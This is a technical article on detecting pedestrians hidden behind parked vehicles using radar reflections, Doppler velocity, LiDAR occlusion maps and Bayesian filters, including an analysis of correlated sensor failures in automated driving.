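Doppler measures only the radial part of the velocity, which along a bent path is the rate at which the whole path gets shorter or longer. To recover the full velocity, Scheiner and colleagues assume that the hidden person moves parallel to the wall. In the example, someone walking along the wall at 1.5 m/s would give a reading of 1.42 m/s. Dividing that reading by the cosine of the angle between the apparent line of sight and the wall gives 1.5 m/s.

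That works for a cyclist riding along a side street past a row of houses, but much less well for a child stepping out from behind the van, who moves at right angles to the wall. At 1.5 m/s, the child would produce a reading of 0.50 m/s, which the formula would convert to about 0.5 m/s along the wall, a third of the true speed and 90° off the true direction. The folded-back positions would still be right, so a system could work out the true course by comparing them over several frames.

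Sideways motion, the main weakness of radar velocity measurement in direct view, is easier to measure by reflection off a wall to the side. In the same example without the van, a radar looking straight at the crossing child would measure a radial velocity of only 0.07 m/s, too little to separate the child from a stationary object in the same cell. Reflection off the wall gives the radar a more oblique view of the child, which makes the radial velocity almost seven times larger.

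### What the 2020 experiment found

Scheiner and colleagues recorded 100 sequences in 21 scenarios, about half with pedestrians and half with cyclists. The reflecting surfaces included plastered house walls, garden walls, garages, a guard rail, parked cars and a concrete kerb. Each hidden person carried a satellite and inertial positioning device to provide their true position, because nobody can reliably label a hidden person from radar points. The team kept 20 sequences from four scenes for validation.

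In the validation scenes, average precision (AP) for pedestrians was 68.15 at the loosest of three overlap thresholds, where the predicted and true boxes have to share a tenth of their combined area. It fell to 44.74 when they had to share half. The looser threshold is defensible because most of the boxes were less than half a metre across, so a small offset greatly reduces the overlap, and a collision warning does not need boxes placed that precisely. PointPillars, a standard detector for point clouds, scored 26.76 at the loosest threshold with the same geometric corrections, so the design of the network mattered too.

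The tracking results are reported separately for hidden and visible people. Tracking accuracy is 1 minus the total number of misses, false alarms and identity mix-ups divided by the number of true objects.

| | Hidden | Visible |
|---|---|---|
| With velocity | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Without velocity | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The system made 42 errors in total for every 100 appearances of a hidden person, compared with 15 for a visible person. That is impressive for people whom no other sensor on the car could detect, but not nearly accurate enough to trigger emergency braking by itself. Adding velocity data improved results for hidden and visible people by similar amounts. This comparison probably understates how much Doppler velocity helps, because the version "without velocity" still received data that the software had filtered by velocity.

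The recordings also suit the method's main assumption. According to the *DopplerNLOS Supplement* to the paper, five people took part on five days, and each pedestrian or cyclist started at the car, moved alongside the reflecting surface until out of range, then turned round and approached again. The scores therefore mostly measure performance on people moving parallel to the wall, and they do not show how well the system would follow someone crossing towards the car's path.

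### People between two parked cars

Kim and colleagues tested a case much closer to the child behind the van. A pedestrian walks out from between two parked cars, and the radar signal reflects off one of those cars. A parked car is harder to use as a reflector than a house wall because it is short and its sides curve. It also won't be on a map, since it may soon drive away.

The system uses a camera and a radar. One neural network finds the parked cars in the camera image, and a second estimates how far away they are. Software then fits a standard car-sized box to each car and shifts the box until it best matches the radar's stationary points. Next, it traces each moving radar point back along its path, reflecting the point wherever the path meets a car. It discards clusters that lie implausibly close to a parked car, and also clusters made up only of direct signals, which it treats as ghosts.

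The team recorded the data on a purpose-built site of 53.5 by 33.5 metres, where a camera 7 metres above the ground recorded true positions. The right-hand columns of the table show the distance between the estimated and true centres of the parked cars, first with radar and then with LiDAR in its place.

| Scenario | Detected before full visibility | Detected before any part was visible | Parked-car error, radar | Parked-car error, LiDAR |
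|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden pedestrian | 1.9 s | 1.4 s | 0.34 m | 0.19 m |
| Two hidden pedestrians, one after the other | 0.95 s | 0.5 s and 0.7 s | 0.29 m | 0.19 m |
| One hidden, one in plain view | 1.4 s | 1.0 s | 0.52 m | 0.18 m |

The figures for "before any part was visible" are the fairer measure of lead time because a good camera or LiDAR can respond to just a head or an arm. On that measure, radar gained between 0.5 and 1.4 seconds, which is still a lot when a collision may be less than a second away.

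But those lead times probably come from a parked test car. Kim and colleagues write that they positioned the vehicle 7 metres from the centre of the intersection during recording, and they give no driving speed. A moving car's view into the gap keeps changing. At 37 km/h, a car would have been almost 20 metres further back 1.9 seconds earlier, and Kim and colleagues note that the nearer parked car narrows the radar's view into the gap when the radar is further back. A driver approaching at that speed could not count on the full 1.9 seconds, and might get much less.

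The scoring is also lenient. After the first detection, the system located the pedestrian correctly in 81% to 90% of frames, but a location counted as correct even if it was off by up to about 1.1 metres in one direction. The average position errors of 0.31 to 0.58 metres exclude the frames that failed this test. The system did worst when another pedestrian was in plain view, because that person created ghosts and obstructed the signal. Having one pedestrian in view while another is hidden seems ordinary on a city street with parked cars, although Kim and colleagues call this scenario unrealistic.

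The study's comparison of LiDAR and radar is its most useful part for the fusion argument. LiDAR located the parked cars with an average error of 0.19 metres, about half the radar's 0.38 metres. The LiDAR error hardly varied between scenarios, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that it comes from imperfect calibration. The radar error grew when a visible pedestrian added stray points, and radar was more accurate in only one of the six measurements. Because the parked car acts as a mirror, any error in its position is doubled in the hidden person's position, which could shift by as much as 0.77 metres with radar and 0.37 metres with LiDAR.

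This supports using LiDAR to find the surface and radar to find the moving object, as in Scheiner and colleagues' design. It does not show that adding LiDAR gives an earlier warning, because Kim and colleagues compared the sensors only on locating the cars and reported pedestrian detection times only with radar. Both versions also relied on the camera to detect the cars first.

### Tracking hidden movers in 2026

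In *Doppler-aided Position-Velocity Tracking of Hidden Objects using mmWave Radar*, Cheon, Garg and Dave (2026) reported much smaller errors, but under much easier conditions. They fixed a low-cost radar in front of a single drywall panel indoors and drove a small robot out of its view, mostly within an area of about 1.5 by 1.5 metres. They recorded 576 sequences with 12 routes, three speeds and four versions of the robot, some wrapped in foil to reflect more strongly. They trained a neural network on 11 routes and tested it on the remaining one.

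The average position error was 15.59 cm for the network's own estimates and 8.95 cm after smoothing. The smoothing used the whole recording, including measurements taken after the moment being estimated. A car has to act before those later measurements exist, so the larger error is more relevant, although Cheon and colleagues note that the smoothing could also run over a short sliding window.

The researchers also took a moving peak in the radar data and reflected its position back across the wall, as if the wall were a perfect mirror. This simple calculation was off by 39.88 cm, so real reflections evidently contain more information than it uses. But the network was trained with one wall and one stationary radar, so it could learn the peculiarities of that set-up. A car passing a new wall every few seconds cannot learn each wall this way.

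Doppler velocity was the most valuable part of the data for finding the robot's position. When Cheon and colleagues averaged it out, the position error rose from 8.95 to 71.22 cm, compared with 46.94 cm when they averaged out distance and 40.82 cm when they averaged out angle. Some of the increase may have come from giving a trained network an unfamiliar kind of data, but the larger effect of velocity is still striking. In another test, a person walked a route that was not in the training data, and the network recovered the path approximately. This result is encouraging, but a single indoor walk is limited evidence.

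### Tests on real streets and from a moving radar

*Mosaic* (Woodford, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested a combination of LiDAR and radar on real streets. The LiDAR maps the reflecting surfaces, as in the 2020 system, but the software also uses small and curved ones, such as lamp posts and the fronts of cars. The team put the radar on a cart at bumper height and collected data from ordinary traffic at a large intersection, a garage entrance and a sharp corner in an underground car park.

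Hidden cars showed up 10 to 27 metres before the first point where a collision was possible. For pedestrians, the distance was up to 1 metre at the intersection (at most 0.7 seconds at a walking speed of 1.5 m/s), 2 to 3 metres at the garage entrance (up to 2 seconds) and 6 to 7 metres at the corner (at least 4 seconds). The team saw only 11 pedestrians across the three sites, so these figures are only examples. Woodford and colleagues consider the performance sufficient, because a car usually cannot plan an evasive manoeuvre around someone who is still on the pavement. An earlier warning would still be useful, because the car could slow down.

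The radar stood still in those tests. In a separate experiment, the team pushed the cart at 2.5 m/s (9 km/h), up to 10 metres from a wall, while a pedestrian moved out of view. The software used the LiDAR to work out the cart's velocity and subtracted its effect from the radar readings. The system detected the hidden pedestrian in 97% of radar snapshots. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the combination at issue, because it tested LiDAR, radar, a hidden pedestrian and a moving platform together. However, it used only one wall and a low speed. The drives by He and colleagues covered higher speeds, but with vehicles as targets and without LiDAR.

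Woodford and colleagues' unoptimised code took 220 milliseconds per scan to find the reflecting surfaces in the LiDAR data. Faster software would shorten this delay, but without it the delay would use up almost half of the shortest lead time that Kim and colleagues measured.

### A usable reflector, enough signal and a moving target

Streets have fewer surfaces that reflect radar well than the diagrams show. Woodford and colleagues measured how well different surfaces relay a signal to a moving pedestrian. The figures below give the total distance from radar to surface to pedestrian at which the radar could still detect the pedestrian, with the surface in the least favourable position along the path.

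| Reflecting surface | Total distance |
|---|---|
| Glass wall | 50–55 m |
| Smooth concrete wall | 31–33 m |
| Small SUV, side | 28–30 m |
| Sedan, side | 16–17 m |
| Rough concrete wall | 12–14 m |
| Traffic light pole | 12–13 m |
| Small SUV, front | 5–6 m |
| Tree trunk | 4–5 m |

The path in the worked example was 21.2 metres long. At that distance, smooth concrete or the side of an SUV would have reflected the radar well enough to reveal the person behind the van, but a rough concrete wall or the side of a sedan probably would not.

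The surface also has to be in the right place. A flat, mirror-like surface reflects an incoming wave in only one direction, so the point on the wall where the signal must bounce depends on where the car and the person are. If the car in the example drives 5 metres forward, that point moves from 11.4 to 13.6 metres along the wall, and a gateway or recess there would interrupt the signal. Woodford and colleagues simulated intersections with smooth concrete buildings on all four corners, which is close to ideal. Flat surfaces alone revealed a hidden vehicle in 55% to 75% of the positions they tried. Including traffic light poles, and paths that go out via one surface and return via another, raised this to between 73% and 95%. At their three real sites, flat surfaces more than a metre wide accounted for under a third of the hidden road users they found, and for none at the large intersection.

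Poles fill the gaps because they reflect in many directions, but this also makes it harder to tell where a signal came from. Even at 3 metres, the radar's angular uncertainty covers 7 cm of a pole 32 cm thick, and the direction of the reflection changes by 39° over those 7 cm. Woodford and colleagues report a position error of 2.89 metres for reflections off a traffic light pole, compared with 0.91 metres off the side of a sedan. *Around the Corner mmWave Imaging in Practical Environments* (2024) shows that careful modelling can recover far more detail from reflections off such surfaces. Its system used poles and curved surfaces to reconstruct the shapes of objects round a corner to within about 2 cm on average, but it first has to map the reflecting surface precisely.

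Even with a wall in the right place, the signal may be too weak. In *Around-the-corner Radar Sensing Using Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface*, Yasmeen, Kundu and Ram (2026) recorded people walking while hidden from the radar by the corner of a brick corridor. The returns showed no detectable walking pattern until the team installed an electronically controlled reflecting panel. Their radar was a low-power laboratory instrument with a wavelength of about 5 cm, so the result does not apply directly to car radar, but it shows how weak a signal may be after reflecting off the wall, the person and the wall again. In one of Scheiner and colleagues' scenes, the hidden person never produced more than three radar points.

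Finally, the hidden person has to be moving. Stationary surroundings return far more signal than a person behind a van, and all the street systems described here use Doppler to filter out whatever is not moving. Cheon and colleagues preserved the weak signals from a stopped robot by measuring the empty room beforehand and subtracting its reflections, but a car cannot do that on a street it has never driven. A child standing still behind the van, waiting to cross, therefore stays invisible to the radar. If the child then starts to run, the lead time is at most the time between the first movement and the moment the child comes into view, which may be a fraction of a second if the child was waiting at the van's corner.

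## How a map of hidden areas changes the reading of sensor data

If a LiDAR scan detects nobody on an open stretch of pavement, the pavement is very probably empty. Detecting nobody behind a parked van is hardly evidence that the space is empty, because the result would be the same if a child were standing there.

Bayes' rule puts numbers on the difference. After a reading without a detection, the odds that a pedestrian is in a given place are the earlier odds multiplied by

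P(no detection | pedestrian there) / P(no detection | nobody there)

Suppose a detector finds 90% of visible pedestrians and 10% of hidden ones, and never gives a false alarm. If the chance that a pedestrian is present was 10% before the reading, a reading with no detection lowers it to 1.1% where the view is clear, but only to 9.1% where something blocks it.

Software that treats all areas alike lowers the estimated chance of a pedestrian to 1.1% in both places. When a first faint radar return then arrives from behind the van, the software has already almost ruled out a pedestrian there and needs much more evidence to reverse that estimate. An occlusion map, which marks the areas a sensor cannot see directly, avoids this mistake without adding measurements, because it lets the software give a missing detection less weight in those areas.

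### Drawing the map

Many automated vehicles already carry something close to an occlusion map. Nuss, Reuter and colleagues (2016), in *A Random Finite Set Approach for Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps*, describe how an occupancy grid divides the ground into cells and estimates the probability that each is occupied. A laser beam makes the cells it crosses probably free and the cell it hits probably occupied. The cells behind the hit are unknown. For each cell, the software updates the odds of occupancy by

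new odds = old odds × p / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of occupancy according to the latest measurement alone. A cell with p = 0.2 has its odds cut to a quarter. An unknown cell has p = 0.5, so its odds stay as they were.

LiDAR is the better sensor for mapping hidden areas because radar alone gives a less certain map, although radar is better at finding someone inside those areas. *Radar-based Dynamic Occupancy Grid Mapping and Object Detection* (2020) treats the cells behind a radar return as uncertain. It also reduces confidence that a cell is free as distance increases, on the assumption that radar detects small objects less often far away. It uses a lower uncertainty for its LiDAR grid. *An Overview on Multimodal Wireless and Visual Sensing for Environment Reconstruction* (2026) warns that missing radar detections do not establish that a region is empty.

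A grid can mark the space behind the van as unknown and still not represent a child who is about to walk out of it. Nuss and colleagues reviewed four grid methods that represent moving objects with particles, each a guess at a position and velocity. All four create particles only where a sensor has measured something, because filling every unobserved area with them would take too much computing power.

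### Searching the LiDAR shadow with radar

An early system for finding occluded pedestrians with LiDAR and radar came from DGIST, a research university in South Korea. A one-page conference paper, *A Low-Complexity Scheme for Partially Occluded Pedestrian Detection Using LIDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion* (2016), introduced the idea. Kwon (2017), in *A Novel Human Detection Scheme and Occlusion Reasoning using LIDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion*, a master's thesis, describes the method and the experiments:

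1. Software groups the LiDAR points into objects and draws two lines from the sensor past the outermost points of each object. The area between the lines, behind the object, is its shadow.
2. The radar software removes the returns from stationary objects and measures the distance and speed of whatever is left.
3. The software overlays the radar's distance reading on the shadows. A hidden object can only be where the two overlap.
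4. If the Doppler reading from that spot has the broad spread of speeds that swinging arms and legs produce, the software reports a pedestrian.

Kwon mounted a 16-channel LiDAR about 2 metres above the ground and, at bumper height, a 24 GHz radar with a 15-metre range. In the occlusion tests, a single pedestrian walked near an obstacle, which was about 4.5 metres away in the indoor example. The table gives the share of frames in which the system detected the pedestrian.

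| Scenario | Frames | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, no obstacle | 868 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Indoors, obstacle in front | 645 | 8.1% | 89.5% |
| Indoors, obstacle to one side | 681 | 14.7% | 97.6% |
| Outdoors, no obstacle | 440 | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Outdoors, obstacle in front | 491 | 0% | 95.7% |
| Outdoors, obstacle to one side | 348 | 15.3% | 92.3% |

The gains are very large, but the evidence is weaker than it might seem from the 3,473 frames. Kwon counts frames, not separate walks, and several hundred frames of one person pacing back and forth are far weaker evidence than several hundred pedestrians. The set-up was also static, according to Palffy and colleagues, so returns from stationary objects were much easier to remove than they would be on a moving car.

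The thesis also classifies the scenarios with the obstacle in front inconsistently, as full occlusion in its table and partial occlusion in the text. In the examples it shows, the LiDAR received no points from the pedestrian, so the pedestrian was fully hidden from the LiDAR. Kwon attributes the radar's success to its position at the bumper. The radar may have had a partly clear view past the obstacle, or it may have relied on indirect returns.

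A more serious gap is that Kwon did not test radar alone. The LiDAR could not detect a person it had no points from, so adding almost any working motion sensor would have raised the detection rate. The results show that radar can detect someone LiDAR misses, but not how much the map of shadows adds to the radar. Kwon also gives no false alarm rate, and the only moving object in the tests was a pedestrian, so they don't show whether the Doppler pattern can distinguish a person from a dog or a cyclist.

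The map probably did add information about direction. Kwon lists a single channel for the radar and makes the search area as wide as the radar's whole field of view, which suggests that the radar measured the pedestrian's distance but not the angle. The LiDAR shadow narrowed down the angle. In one indoor test, two shadows overlapped the radar's search area, and the software chose the one closest to the measured distance. That worked in a room with one obstacle and some radar absorbers, but a row of parked cars casts many shadows at similar distances.

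### Counting the returns to expect

Kwon's map marks each area as either visible or hidden, and the system uses both sensors in visible areas but only radar in hidden ones. Palffy and colleagues built a filter that uses the map more gradually, by adjusting the expected number of detections from each place.

The filter covers an area 4.5 metres wide and 14 metres long in front of the car, which is small enough to fill with particles even where the sensors detect nothing. One of its 1,000 particles represents "no pedestrian", and each of the other 999 represents a pedestrian at a possible position and velocity. After every sensor reading, the filter raises the weight of the particles that fit the reading well and lowers the weight of the others. The probability that a pedestrian is present is the combined weight of the 999 pedestrian particles.

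The number of radar returns in a frame follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. With an average of λ returns, the probability of exactly k is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

Palffy and colleagues set three averages for the number of radar returns per frame. A visible pedestrian produces 1.5, because several parts of the body often reflect the signal. A hidden pedestrian produces 0.3, through indirect reflections. Noise adds 0.1 in every case, so the average total is 1.6 for a visible pedestrian, 0.4 for a hidden one and 0.1 when no pedestrian is present.

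The probability of a frame with no returns is then e^(−1.6) = 0.20 with a visible pedestrian, e^(−0.4) = 0.67 with a hidden one and e^(−0.1) = 0.90 with nobody there. An empty frame therefore multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 0.20/0.90 = 0.22 in a visible place and by 0.67/0.90 = 0.74 in a hidden one. A 10% chance of a pedestrian falls to 2.4% in the visible place and 7.6% in the hidden one.

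When a return does arrive, the filter also checks how well its position and radial velocity match each particle. Suppose they are ρ times as likely to come from a pedestrian at that place as from noise. One return then multiplies the odds by

e^(−s) × (1 + ρ × s / 0.1)

where s is the expected number of returns from the pedestrian, 1.5 or 0.3.

| Radar frame | Factor, visible place | Factor, hidden place |
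|---|---|---|
| No return | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| One return that fits a pedestrian and noise equally well (ρ = 1) | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| One return that fits a pedestrian ten times better (ρ = 10) | 34 | 23 |

A filter without a map uses the "visible" column everywhere. Palffy and colleagues give two reasons why their filter does better. It does not treat a lack of detections from a hidden area as strong evidence that no road user is there. It also gives more weight to the detections that do come from there, because their number is close to what the filter predicts for a hidden area.

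The first reason is sound, but the second does not follow from these radar settings. If a single return from behind the van fits a pedestrian well, it raises the odds by a factor of 34 without the map and only 23 with it. The filter with the map gives the return more weight than the filter without it only when ρ is below about 0.46, which means the return fits noise at least twice as well as it fits a pedestrian.

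The benefit for radar must therefore come from the empty frames. In the model, a hidden pedestrian produces an empty frame two times in three. Suppose the chance of a pedestrian starts at 10%, and the radar records two empty frames followed by one return with ρ = 10. With the map, the chance ends at 58%. Without it, the return gives a larger boost, but the two empty frames lower the chance so much that it ends at only 16%. At the radar's rate of about 13 frames a second, the three frames take less than a quarter of a second.

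This example leaves out the camera, the pedestrian's movement and the filter's allowance for new arrivals, which matters over longer periods. Without that allowance, thirteen empty frames in a row would multiply the odds by 0.02 even in a hidden place, so the filter would nearly rule out a hidden child after one second without detections. The filter therefore includes, at every step, a chance that a pedestrian has just entered the area. *Occlusion aware sensor fusion for early crossing pedestrian detection* (Pálffy, Kooij and Gavrila, 2019) describes the first version of the filter, which set this chance at 20% per step. With no occlusion and no detections, the probability of a pedestrian settled at 0.021.

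The model also treats each frame as an independent chance to detect the pedestrian, which is unlikely to be true of real indirect returns. If a tyre blocks the path under the van, it may block it for many frames, and the filter will count each one as new evidence that nobody is there. The model uses the same figure of 0.3 behind every vehicle, but Palffy and colleagues suggest lowering it for longer vehicles and note that a wall leaves no gap underneath for the signal.

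The system uses camera images to detect pedestrians and to build the occlusion map, which it does by finding parked vehicles and fitting a rectangle to each. For each hidden position, the filter calculates how much of a person should be visible above the parked vehicle, which might be the head and shoulders behind a car but nothing behind a tall van. It then treats a small image patch labelled "pedestrian" as a plausible detection if the patch is about the right height for its position. This helps when a person is partly hidden, because a detector for whole people might reject the patch.

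### The test on 501 recordings

Palffy and colleagues drove past parked vehicles in Delft at an average of 4 m/s (14 km/h), each time with at least one pedestrian behind a vehicle. The pedestrian stepped out in 249 recordings and stayed behind the vehicle in 252, pretending, for example, to make a phone call or pack groceries. Fifteen people took part, and the recordings include more than 100 different parked cars and vans.

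To compare the systems, the team lined up the 249 walking recordings at the moment the middle of the pedestrian's body came into view. They averaged each system's probability of a pedestrian over all the recordings and noted when the average passed 0.5. The table shows how much sooner that happened with radar, camera and map together.

| Compared with | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Camera alone, no map | 0.26 s |
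| The same, behind cars only | 0.30 s |
| The same, behind vans only | 0.12 s |
| Radar and camera, no map | 0.15 s |
| The 2019 version of the filter, with a coarser map | 0.06 s |

Adding radar without a map therefore gained about 0.11 seconds, and adding the map gained another 0.15 without extra hardware. The map's accuracy seems to matter less than having one. The 2019 version gave each parked vehicle a single distance and a simple box shape, and did not check height or radial velocity, but it still beat fusion without a map.

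The full system gained time over the camera in about 68% of the individual walking recordings and none in the rest, so a car could not count on the 0.26-second gain.

The earlier test gave similar results with less data (83 recordings, three pedestrians and nine parked vehicles). For pedestrians behind cars, the filter of Pálffy and colleagues reached a stricter threshold of 0.8 about 0.3 seconds before the camera alone and 0.12 seconds before fusion without a map. The same group ran both tests with the same kind of radar, so they are not independent confirmation.

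The lead time behind vans was less than half of that behind cars. This is disappointing for the safety argument, because a van hides a pedestrian from the camera completely until the pedestrian emerges, so radar should have the most to add there. In the 2019 test, both the radar and the camera also detected pedestrians 0.25 to 0.5 seconds later behind vans than behind cars. The team had not expected the radar delay, since a vehicle's height should make little difference to radar. They attribute it to the vans' greater length, which makes it harder for the signal to travel underneath.

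Some of the gain may also come from the radar's position on the car, and a second camera in the same place would have gained the same time. Palffy and colleagues point out that their radar was in the front bumper, with a slightly better view past the parked vehicle than the camera behind the windscreen. If the camera is 2 metres further back than the radar, and the van's far corner is 3 metres ahead of the bumper and 1.5 metres to the side, the radar can see 20 centimetres further behind the van, measured one metre past the corner. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers that distance in 0.13 seconds. With the corner 10 metres ahead, the advantage shrinks to less than 0.02 seconds.

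### Does the map cause false alarms?

A filter that assumes someone may be behind every parked car starts from a higher probability than one that does not, so it will reach any fixed threshold sooner even if its detections are no better. Palffy and colleagues describe the higher starting point as deliberate caution, similar to a driver's. But part of the 0.15-second gain over fusion without a map may come from the starting point alone, which makes the gain hard to interpret.

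To settle this, researchers would need to drive past parked vehicles with nobody behind them, adjust each system's threshold until all the systems gave false alarms equally often, and then compare lead times. This is not possible with the 501 recordings because every one includes a pedestrian behind a vehicle.

Palffy and colleagues multiplied the probability that a pedestrian is present by the probability that this pedestrian is about to enter the road, judged from position and sideways speed. When the pedestrian stayed put, the result remained small throughout, rising slightly as the car approached and falling again after it had passed, though the filters with a map gave somewhat higher values than those without. This is encouraging for streets where people stand beside their cars, but less informative about streets where most parked cars have nobody behind them and a stray radar return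 could be enough to produce an alarm. The common errors they list include stationary radar points that seem to move because the car's own motion was estimated wrongly, and trees detected as people in the camera images.

Kim and colleagues, who located pedestrians between parked cars by tracing reflected radar signals, criticise the filter on other grounds. They object that it assumes the pedestrian is only partly hidden, with the head visible, which reduces both the range and the time available. This is not quite fair, because the recordings include vans and the filter allows for some radar returns even from a fully hidden person. Their stronger objection is that the filter uses the parked vehicle only to sort the radar points and does not calculate where the signal bounced, so it may treat a signal reflected off a neighbouring car as noise.

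### What LiDAR would change

All these lead times are for radar with a stereo camera. Palffy and colleagues recorded LiDAR data on the same drives but did not use it. LiDAR should be well suited to drawing the map because it measures the outline of a parked vehicle directly, whereas a stereo camera calculates distance from small differences between two images.

The lead time over LiDAR alone is much harder to guess. The test car's LiDAR was on the roof and might have detected a pedestrian's head before the camera did, in which case radar would add less. But a few LiDAR points on a head are harder to recognise as a person than a patch of camera image, so a radar return from the same place could help more. Each sensor would also need its own map of hidden areas, because the radar and LiDAR are mounted in different places.

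Nuss and colleagues combined laser and radar in one Bayesian grid in 2016, but to track occupied cells in general rather than to find pedestrians behind parked cars. The closest recent work with LiDAR is Menezes and Campbell's *A Semantic and Occlusion-Aware GM-PHD Filter* (2026). Their tracker assigns a higher probability to new road users appearing along the edges of hidden areas, on pavements and at the limits of the sensor's view, so it can start tracking them sooner. On LiDAR recordings from the public dataset KITTI, it was as quick as or quicker than two alternatives that spread this probability more evenly, in 70% and 72% of cases.

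Menezes and Campbell measure the delay from the first detection to the start of tracking. Their method can therefore save time once a child has stepped into view, but it cannot reveal a hidden child, and it uses no radar. In their simulations, a rival method that starts a possible track at every new detection usually had a shorter delay, but its precision dropped sharply as false detections increased.

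A map that marks each place as either hidden or visible does not account for uncertainty about where objects are. When a bus drives between the sensor and a pedestrian, the tracker may not know exactly where either of them is. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (Krejčí, Kost and colleagues, 2025) averages the chance of detection over all the possibilities. If a detector finds 90% of visible pedestrians and 10% of hidden ones, a 50% chance that the bus is in the way gives a 50% chance of detection. A missed detection then halves the odds that the pedestrian is there. If the map had simply marked the place as visible, the miss would have cut the odds to a tenth, and if it had marked the place as hidden, they would have barely changed. The method would suit any sensor, but the paper demonstrates it with camera tracking.

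No published test seems to have run a filter of this kind on LiDAR and 4D radar together. The Delft recordings would be a good start, since they contain LiDAR and radar data for all 501 scenes, although that radar does not measure vertical angle. Palffy and colleagues expect that with a radar that measures it, the filter could keep returns from below a parked vehicle, which may have come from someone behind it, and discard those from the vehicle's own bodywork.

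## Missed objects and false alarms when two sensors are combined

Redundancy is the simplest reason to give a car both LiDAR and radar. If a LiDAR detector misses 20% of pedestrians, a radar detector misses 30%, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3).

Occlusion breaks the assumption that the two sensors fail independently, because a van that blocks the LiDAR's view usually blocks the radar's direct view too. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single event defeats several safeguards at once.

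Suppose 10% of pedestrians are hidden from both sensors and produce no indirect returns. Of the other 90%, the LiDAR misses 20% and the radar 30%, independently. The overall miss rates are then:

- LiDAR alone: 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%
- Radar alone: 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 37%
- Both sensors at once: 10% + 0.9 × 6% = 15.4%

Multiplying the overall miss rates of 28% and 37% would give 10.4%, about a third too low. Adding radar still cuts misses from 28% to 15.4%. But hidden pedestrians make up about two thirds of the remaining misses, and better detection of visible people would not reduce those misses.

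Multiplying the two sensors' miss rates underestimates how often both miss the same pedestrian, and the error factor grows as the sensors improve. If only 1% of pedestrians are hidden from both sensors, and each sensor misses 1% of the rest, each has an overall miss rate of about 2%. Multiplying these rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.04%, but the actual rate is about 1%, which is 25 times as high.

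Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, describe shared failures with a correlation, ρ. If two systems each fail with a small probability p, both fail together with a probability of about

ρp + p²

If two systems each fail one time in a thousand, a correlation of 0.01 between their failures makes joint failures about eleven times as common as they would be if the systems failed independently.

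The error correlations they measured were much higher, between 0.57 and 0.74 for pairs of neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs, even when the networks had different designs and training data. At a correlation of 0.6, a second network would catch only about 40% of the first one's failures. Showing the networks different views of 3D digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation but did not make the errors independent. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that these results do not apply directly to cameras, LiDAR and radar, which differ much more. However, a parked van blocks the direct view of all three.

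Shared failures also make safety harder to prove. One analysis estimates that, at best, showing directly that a perception system is safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. With two independent subsystems, 52 million would be enough, but a correlation of 0.01 between their failures raises that to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Testing subsystems separately is also impossible for a single network that fuses the data early, although early fusion may be better for detecting a partly hidden child.

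### Accepting one report or requiring two

A car with two sensors needs a rule for what to do when only one of them reports an object. The table continues the example in which 10% of pedestrians are hidden. Its false alarm rates are assumptions for illustration. In 1,000 places with nobody there, the LiDAR gives 10 false alarms and the radar gives 50, independently of each other.

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False alarms per 1,000 empty places |
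|---|---|---|
| LiDAR alone | 28% | 10 |
| Radar alone | 37% | 50 |
| Accept a report from either | 15.4% | 59.5 |
| Require reports from both | 49.6% | 0.5 |

A system that requires both sensors to detect an object before it acts has almost no false alarms, but it misses far more pedestrians than LiDAR alone. Adding a radar therefore reduces missed detections only if the system sometimes acts on a radar report that the LiDAR has not confirmed.

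Indirect returns make the choice of rule more important. If the radar detected 30% of the hidden pedestrians by reflection, the either-sensor rule would miss 12.4% of all pedestrians instead of 15.4%. The both-sensor rule would still miss 49.6%, because the LiDAR could not detect those hidden pedestrians.

A majority vote among three subsystems is a compromise between missed objects and false alarms. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gives an upper bound on how often such a vote is wrong. If each subsystem errs with probability p, and any two err together at most c times as often as they would if their errors were independent, the majority is wrong with probability at most 3cp². The paper argues that some pairs of sensors have uncorrelated errors, which would keep c small.

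That is plausible for rain, which affects cameras much more than radar, but not for occlusion. In the example with 1% of pedestrians hidden, c is about 25. If the three subsystems use a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, a van blocks both the camera and the LiDAR, so the radar is outvoted even when it has detected the child.

Designers can avoid voting by combining confidence scores or features, but they face the same trade-off when they choose the threshold for action.

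If both sensors must agree, the system also has to decide whether a radar detection and a LiDAR detection come from the same object. If the radar's actual direction differs by 1° from the direction set in the software, an object 30 metres ahead appears half a metre to one side, about the width of a pedestrian. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) lists vibration and accidents as causes of misalignment and cites a method that corrects it using returns from stationary surroundings.

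*Empirical Spatial Divergence and Heavy-Tail Error Analysis of FMCW Radar vs. LiDAR* (Bannur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the two sensors agree in traffic in Hyderabad, India. For about 410,000 raw radar detections, the median distance to the nearest LiDAR point was 1.16 metres. A rule that paired radar detections only with LiDAR points within half a metre would have rejected more than half of the detections. Part of the gap arises because radar passes through a car's plastic bumper and reflects off the metal 0.3 to 0.8 metres behind it. Some of it may come from misalignment, since the paper describes correcting for the sensors' positions but not their angles.

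### Ghost objects and the limits of a LiDAR check

The reflections that can reveal a hidden child also create false objects. When a visible pedestrian walks past a smooth wall, the radar may report the pedestrian in the right place and a ghost object behind the wall. 4D radar still has this problem. *Robust 3D Multi-Object Tracking via 4D mmWave Radar-Camera Fusion* notes that reflections from the ground and between vehicles can produce many false targets, especially on streets lined with tall buildings.

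LiDAR can reveal a false radar detection, or ghost, only where it has a clear view. If the radar shows a pedestrian on an open stretch of road and the LiDAR's beams pass straight through that spot, the radar detection is probably false. If the spot is behind a van, the van blocks the beams, so a missing LiDAR detection is hardly evidence either way.

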